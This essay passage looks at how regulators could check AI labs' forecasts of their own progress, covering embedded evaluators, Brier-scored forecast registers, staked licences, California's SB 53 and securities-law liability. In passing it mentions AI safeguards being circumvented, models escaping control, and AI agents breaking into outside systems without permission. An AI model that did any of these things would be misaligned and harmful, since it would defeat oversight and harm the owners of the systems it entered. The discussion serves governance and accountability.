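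Patel also accepts that released models might have to refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that rival countries can't use them to speed up their own research. But then outsiders couldn't test the ability that matters most to forecasts of recursive self-improvement. The rule would work better if the lab also had to give government testers a version without that restriction. So far, the idea is only a proposal in an essay of 2 December.

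### What each arrangement can confirm

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | What it can confirm | Status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential briefing | Selected officials | A specific finding | In use for the cryptographic weaknesses | The lab chooses what to bring |
| Government testing | Official testers | What a model can do before release | Voluntary | Late for internal models, or never |
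| SB 53 summaries | A California state office | What the lab concluded about internal use | Required by law | The lab writes them |
| Embedded evaluators | METR and others | The pace of research and whether the lab keeps its promises | Running at Anthropic | The lab can end access |
| Reviewed risk reports | METR | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Several reviews since October 2025 | Evidence may never enter the report |
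| Accord audits | The auditor and the company's board | Whether safety controls work | Voluntary pledge by six companies | No settled standard |
| Machine-checked proofs | Anyone | That a result is correct | Published for the lattice results | No record of attempts, cost or human help |
| Compulsory release | Anyone | What the public version can do | Proposal only | Misuse |

Every entry in the third column concerns something that already exists. To check a forecast, an evaluator has to break it into its inputs and see which she can measure.

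Suppose a lab forecasts that in 12 months its AI will be able to run whole research projects. It reasons that the remaining progress would have taken 24 months at the old pace, and that it is now working twice as fast. An evaluator embedded in the lab can check the speed. If she would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, which is METR's range for Anthropic, the forecast becomes 8 to 18 months. But no inspection of today's models can show that the remaining progress would have taken 24 months at the old pace. If it would have taken 48, the lab will need 24 months even at double speed.

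The speed is also hard to estimate. METR estimated that scores on one combined benchmark index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Similar access to other labs would help show which is right.

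Short-range forecasts are easier to check. METR saw Anthropic's predictions of how a future model would score, so it can compare them with the results once that model exists. A record of ten such predictions would help a regulator judge the lab's estimates of its own progress long before a forecast about 2029 could be checked. It would be much weaker evidence about the lab's judgement of how far its models still are from the forecast capability.

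### Who picks the checker, and who pays

An honest evaluator can still give a biased picture if the lab chose her. Suppose five evaluators would honestly estimate a lab's speed-up at 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 times. The lab would invite the one with the lowest estimate if it wanted to avoid regulation, and the one with the highest if it wanted to excite investors. Such disagreement is realistic, since even METR's own team was not unanimous about Anthropic.

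Evaluators may also have financial ties to the lab. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A regulator should apply that test to each evaluator and ask Accenture, for example, whether it earns money from selling services built on Claude.

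The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

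AI regulators could copy the central fund fairly easily by charging the labs a fee and paying evaluators from it. Assigning evaluators at random is harder because few organisations have the skill to assess an advanced AI lab, and choosing at random between only two or three would achieve little. Repeating measurements is also difficult, since a second team would need the same sensitive access as the first. A regulator could start by having a second team redo one part of an assessment, such as the benchmark calculations. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to keep them independent.

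## Can labs be made to answer for wrong forecasts?

A lab can open its records to an evaluator and still lose nothing if its forecast turns out wrong. If the lab would lose something, a regulator has more reason to believe the forecast, and the size of the potential loss determines how far the regulator can believe it.

### Scoring a dated probability

The simplest arrangement is a register of forecasts. For each one, the lab gives the regulator an event, a deadline, a probability and the name of whoever will decide whether the event happened. After the deadline, the regulator applies a scoring rule, a formula that grades the probability against the outcome. A common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score, where lower is better, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1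 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a lab believes that one of its models has a 20 per cent chance of passing a certain test by June.

| What the lab says | Penalty if the model passes | Penalty if it doesn't | Penalty the lab expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

If the penalty is the squared error of the forecast, a lab minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. A lab that believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from real uncertainty, so the lab can't avoid it, and any misstatement adds the second.

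However, a lab may also gain from a high number. Suppose raising the reported probability from 0 to 1 is worth g to the lab, in proportion, and the regulator multiplies the Brier score by S to set a fine. The lab will exaggerate until another point of probability adds as much to the expected fine as it brings in, which happens at

p = q + g/(2S)

If g is $100 million and S is $500 million, the lab exaggerates by 10 percentage points. A lab that believes the probability is 20 per cent reports 30 per cent, which brings in $10 million and adds $5 million to its expected fine. If it reported 40 per cent, it would bring in $20 million and add $20 million to its expected fine, so it would gain nothing.

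A regulator who knows g can subtract the 10 points. The lab will still say 30 per cent, because the correction doesn't change what it gains or pays for an extra point. Under cheap talk, the same correction would make the lab exaggerate more. The correction fails only for labs that believe 90 per cent or more, because they all say 100. If the regulator knows only that g is between $50 million and $150 million, she can infer from a report of 30 per cent that the lab believes something between 15 and 25.

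Investors' reactions could make g far larger. If moving a public forecast from 0 to 100 per cent raised Anthropic's market value of roughly $2 trillion by only 1 per cent, g would be $20 billion. Keeping the exaggeration to 10 points would then require an S of $100 billion, about three-quarters of the money that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand before it sold shares. A regulator is unlikely to threaten a fine that large over a forecast, so she should let labs submit their forecasts under seal. Investors and rivals then wouldn't see the number before the deadline, and a lab would gain only from the regulator's reaction.

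A fine can also give a lab a reason to arrange the outcome. A lab that said 90 per cent would pay $5 million if the event happened and $405 million if it didn't, so it would save $400 million by making the event happen. A lab that said 10 per cent would have the same incentive to prevent the event, or to make sure nobody ran the test. Somebody outside the lab therefore has to control when and how the test takes place.

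### Licences with a stake

Money at risk can also make evidence about existing models more credible. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme in which a provider pays a fee to enter a market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps what the provider may earn, and the cap depends on how its model does on the regulator's tests. The regulator writes the menu so that a provider whose model breaks the rules can't expect to earn back the fee, whichever licence it picks.

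In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and the highest possible cap is 250. The simplest licence with those figures would use a single test and let the provider earn up to 250 if its model passes and nothing if it fails. If a bad model passes at most 6 per cent of the time, its provider expects to earn at most 15, which only covers the fee, so it has no reason to apply. A provider whose model passes 80 per cent of the time expects to earn 200.

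The licence in the experiment was more gradual. The provider staked its fee on its model's compliance. After each test item, the stake grew if the result was more likely from a compliant model than from a similar non-compliant one, and shrank if it was less likely. The models had to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. In the training pictures, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by using the background. A model trained in the ordinary way, which often relied on this shortcut, never earned back the fee. A model trained to rely on it less reached the cap of 250.

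The regulator needs only test results for this, not training data or code. The provider uses its private information when it decides whether to apply, so an application is evidence that the provider expects its model to pass.

The scheme works perfectly only if a random mixture of forbidden models is always forbidden too. Suppose the rules require at least 60 on both a hacking-safety test and a biology-safety test. One model scores 100 and 40, and another scores 40 and 100, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random averages 70 on both tests and passes. The regulator must either admit this mixture or reject it along with sound models that score 70 on both. She could avoid this by requiring a minimum weighted average of the two scores instead, but then a very good biology score could make up for a dangerous hacking score.

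The calculation also assumes that the lab gains nothing beyond the licence. If news of a licence would raise a lab's market value by more than the fee, the lab might apply with a model it expected to fail. The scheme also requires evidence that exists when the lab applies, so it suits a claim such as "our internal model can't do this" much better than a forecast about 2029.

### False statements about risk

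Existing law mostly punishes dishonesty or carelessness rather than error. California's SB 53 comes closest to a law on labs' warnings. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, it bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about the models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misstating whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

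The ban exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes it, so a sincere forecast must also be reasonable to be exempt. But when experts' dates for AGI differ by decades, a court would find it hard to call many sincere forecasts unreasonable.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban further. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. "Superintelligence by 2028" describes none of these. Amodei's botnet forecast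 comes closer because it describes an autonomous cyberattack, but the ban covers risks from a developer's own models, and he was writing about swarms in general.

The penalty is also small. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. If S is $1 million and g is $100 million, then under the formula above the lab would always say 100 per cent.

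Labs that report to the US government face a tougher rule. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even when not under oath, with a maximum sentence of usually five years in prison. A forecast that turns out wrong isn't a false statement, but a lab misstates its own belief if it tells an agency that something has an 80 per cent chance of happening when its internal documents record 20 per cent. Prosecutors could in principle prove this from the documents, so a regulator should ask for a numerical probability rather than a word such as "likely", and for the lab's internal forecasts from the same month.

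### What investors can sue over

Securities law covers more kinds of statement, because it applies to anything false or misleading that would matter to a reasonable investor. Its anti-fraud rules also bind private firms such as OpenAI, as Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) note in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US share markets.

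In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a share-sale filing isn't false merely because it turns out wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission made it misleading. A lab that put a forecast in such a filing and withheld tests pointing the other way could be liable on the second ground.

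In 1995, Congress gave forecasts extra protection, known as the safe harbour. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors can't win a suit over a forecast if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added meaningful cautions. They also can't win without proving that the speaker knew it was false. The company has no duty to update the forecast. But this protection applies only to companies that file regular public reports, and it excludes initial public offerings.

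| Forecast | Does the safe harbour protect it from investors' suits? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, before it went public | No, because it did not yet file regular reports |
| Anthropic's, made in connection with its November share sale | No, because it was a first share sale |
| Anthropic's, now that it is a listed company | Yes, if it added cautions or did not know the forecast was false |
| OpenAI's, while it remains private | No |

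A lab outside the safe harbour can still use "bespeaks caution", a defence that courts developed. The law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that private companies can use it too, provided they gave enough warning and didn't intend to deceive. Even a listed lab may not get statutory protection for every forecast. The statute lists revenue projections, product plans and the assumptions behind them, so a bare claim about when superintelligence will arrive might not qualify.

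Exposure to lawsuits seems to make companies say less about the future. Rose observes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA’s Safe Harbor* that companies do not share their projections when they first sell shares to the public. Many companies that instead went public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money first and finds a business later, published projections, commonly assuming that the safe harbour protected them from such lawsuits.

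The same exposure makes companies say more about risk. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the risk section takes up about 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Listing a risk helps protect a company from lawsuits, so companies list remote risks along with close ones, and a regulator learns little from seeing a risk listed. Admissions about the past are better evidence. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which tells a regulator that circumvention has already happened.

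The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice to that effect. A prospectus is also written for investors, which limits its use to regulators. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing covers dangers to shareholders but says little about dangers to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

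So far, authorities have mostly pursued exaggeration about existing products, which lawyers call AI washing. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, alleging that workers in the Philippines were making purchases he had told investors AI made. Private suits have also become more common. Strauss and colleagues cite 7 securities class actions over AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. Records and witnesses can settle whether an app uses AI, but not whether AGI will arrive in 2029.

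### Governing AI through company reports

Strauss and colleagues want to make securities disclosure a main tool of AI governance. They base their proposal on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which they think has made reports faster and easier to compare. The SEC would begin with guidance on which AI incidents are material, such as a model failure that misprices loans. Companies would then report those incidents within four business days on Form 8-K, which they already use for urgent news, and describe their AI risks and controls in their annual reports. The SEC would keep prosecuting AI washing. Congress would also reverse parts of a 2012 law that, among other things, raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders a company can generally have before it must report publicly.

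Their evidence of a gap comes from 8-K filings about AI between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a language model to classify 7,440 of these filings, and it rated 66.6 per cent positive and 18.4 per cent negative. Companies have more good news than bad in a boom, so the imbalance alone doesn't prove they were hiding anything.

This regime would give a regulator a better record of failures but not much help with forecasts. Its trigger would be a meaningful effect on a company's operations, customers or finances, and deliberately not "an abstract AI capability". An internal model that could run whole research projects would not trigger it until the model had such an effect, which might be months after its first use.

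The SEC, by contrast, released a plan in May 2026 that would let large newly listed companies avoid many of its strongest disclosure rules for up to five years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026). SEC chair Paul Atkins defended the change in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026), pointing out that the company size at which the fullest rules apply had not changed since 2005. The plan would ease the rules for companies like Anthropic, which listed six months later.

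### What penalties cannot do

A fine for error falls on honest labs too. With S at $500 million, a lab that believes the probability is 20 per cent and says so expects to pay $80 million, while a lab that makes no forecast pays nothing. A reader of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* similarly objected that the California ban gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because somebody might later call a statement misleading. The missing projections in first share sales suggest that this worry is realistic.

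A regulator can make forecasts compulsory, as SB 53 does for summaries of internal risk assessments. She can also score the lab against her own estimate. If that estimate is 50 per cent, it earns a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose she pays the lab when its penalty is lower than hers and charges it when its penalty is higher, at $500 million times the difference. An honest lab with an expected penalty of 0.16 would then expect to gain 0.09 × $500 million, or $45 million. The lab still does best by being honest, because nothing it says affects her score. The drawback is that the public would be paying AI companies for their forecasts.

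Scoring hardly works for small probabilities. Suppose one lab puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90 per cent likely under the first forecast and 99 per cent likely under the second, so they would favour the second by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Even under a rule that makes a 10-point exaggeration cost millions, a lab that believed 1 per cent and said 0.1 per cent would add only about $40,000 to its expected fine.

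A lab may also dispute whether the event happened. A loose term like OpenAI's "automated research intern" leaves a lot of room for such disputes, so the register should name the test and the model version too.

A penalty means little after a catastrophe, because a company that had caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might be bankrupt before anyone could fine it. Taking a deposit in advance would solve that problem for a large disaster, but not for human extinction, because no one would survive to claim the money.

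### Three questions to ask now

Forecasts about the next few months avoid most of these difficulties, provided somebody can measure the result. Their probabilities are usually neither tiny nor close to certain, and the company will almost certainly still be there to pay. A regulator could ask each lab to lodge sealed probabilities on these three by the end of January 2027:

- By 30 June 2027, will any of your models, released or internal, break into a secret test network built by AISI in at least five of ten attempts, if no model had broken into it by January?
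- If an outside evaluator repeats METR's assessment at your company using data up to 30 June 2027, will its central estimate be that you are improving your models more than 2.5 times as fast as before?
- Between 1 February and 30 June 2027, will any of your AI agents get into an outside computer system without permission, in an incident that SB 53 requires you to report?

The answers bear on the labs' most alarming forecasts, which concern hacking, recursive self-improvement and loss of control. AISI would need access to internal models to check the answer on hacking. A lab that had put the chance of a loss-of-control incident at 5 per cent would have a reason to overlook one, so an embedded evaluator should check the logs.

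A single forecast would prove little, but a series could expose habitual exaggeration. Suppose a lab gives a 50 per cent chance to each of 20 separate events whose true chance is 20 per cent. About four of them should happen, rather than the ten the lab's forecasts imply, and ten or more would happen by luck only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the regulator asked each lab three new questions every quarter, it would have 24 forecasts from each in two years.

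AI progress tends to surprise people on many measures at once, so a lab's answers wouldn't be fully independent and the regulator might need more of them. Asking every lab the same questions would help. If all the labs miss in the same direction, either progress surprised them all or they share a bias. If one lab's probabilities are well above both its rivals' and the results, that lab is probably exaggerating or sincerely overconfident. Either way, the regulator should discount its longer-term forecasts.
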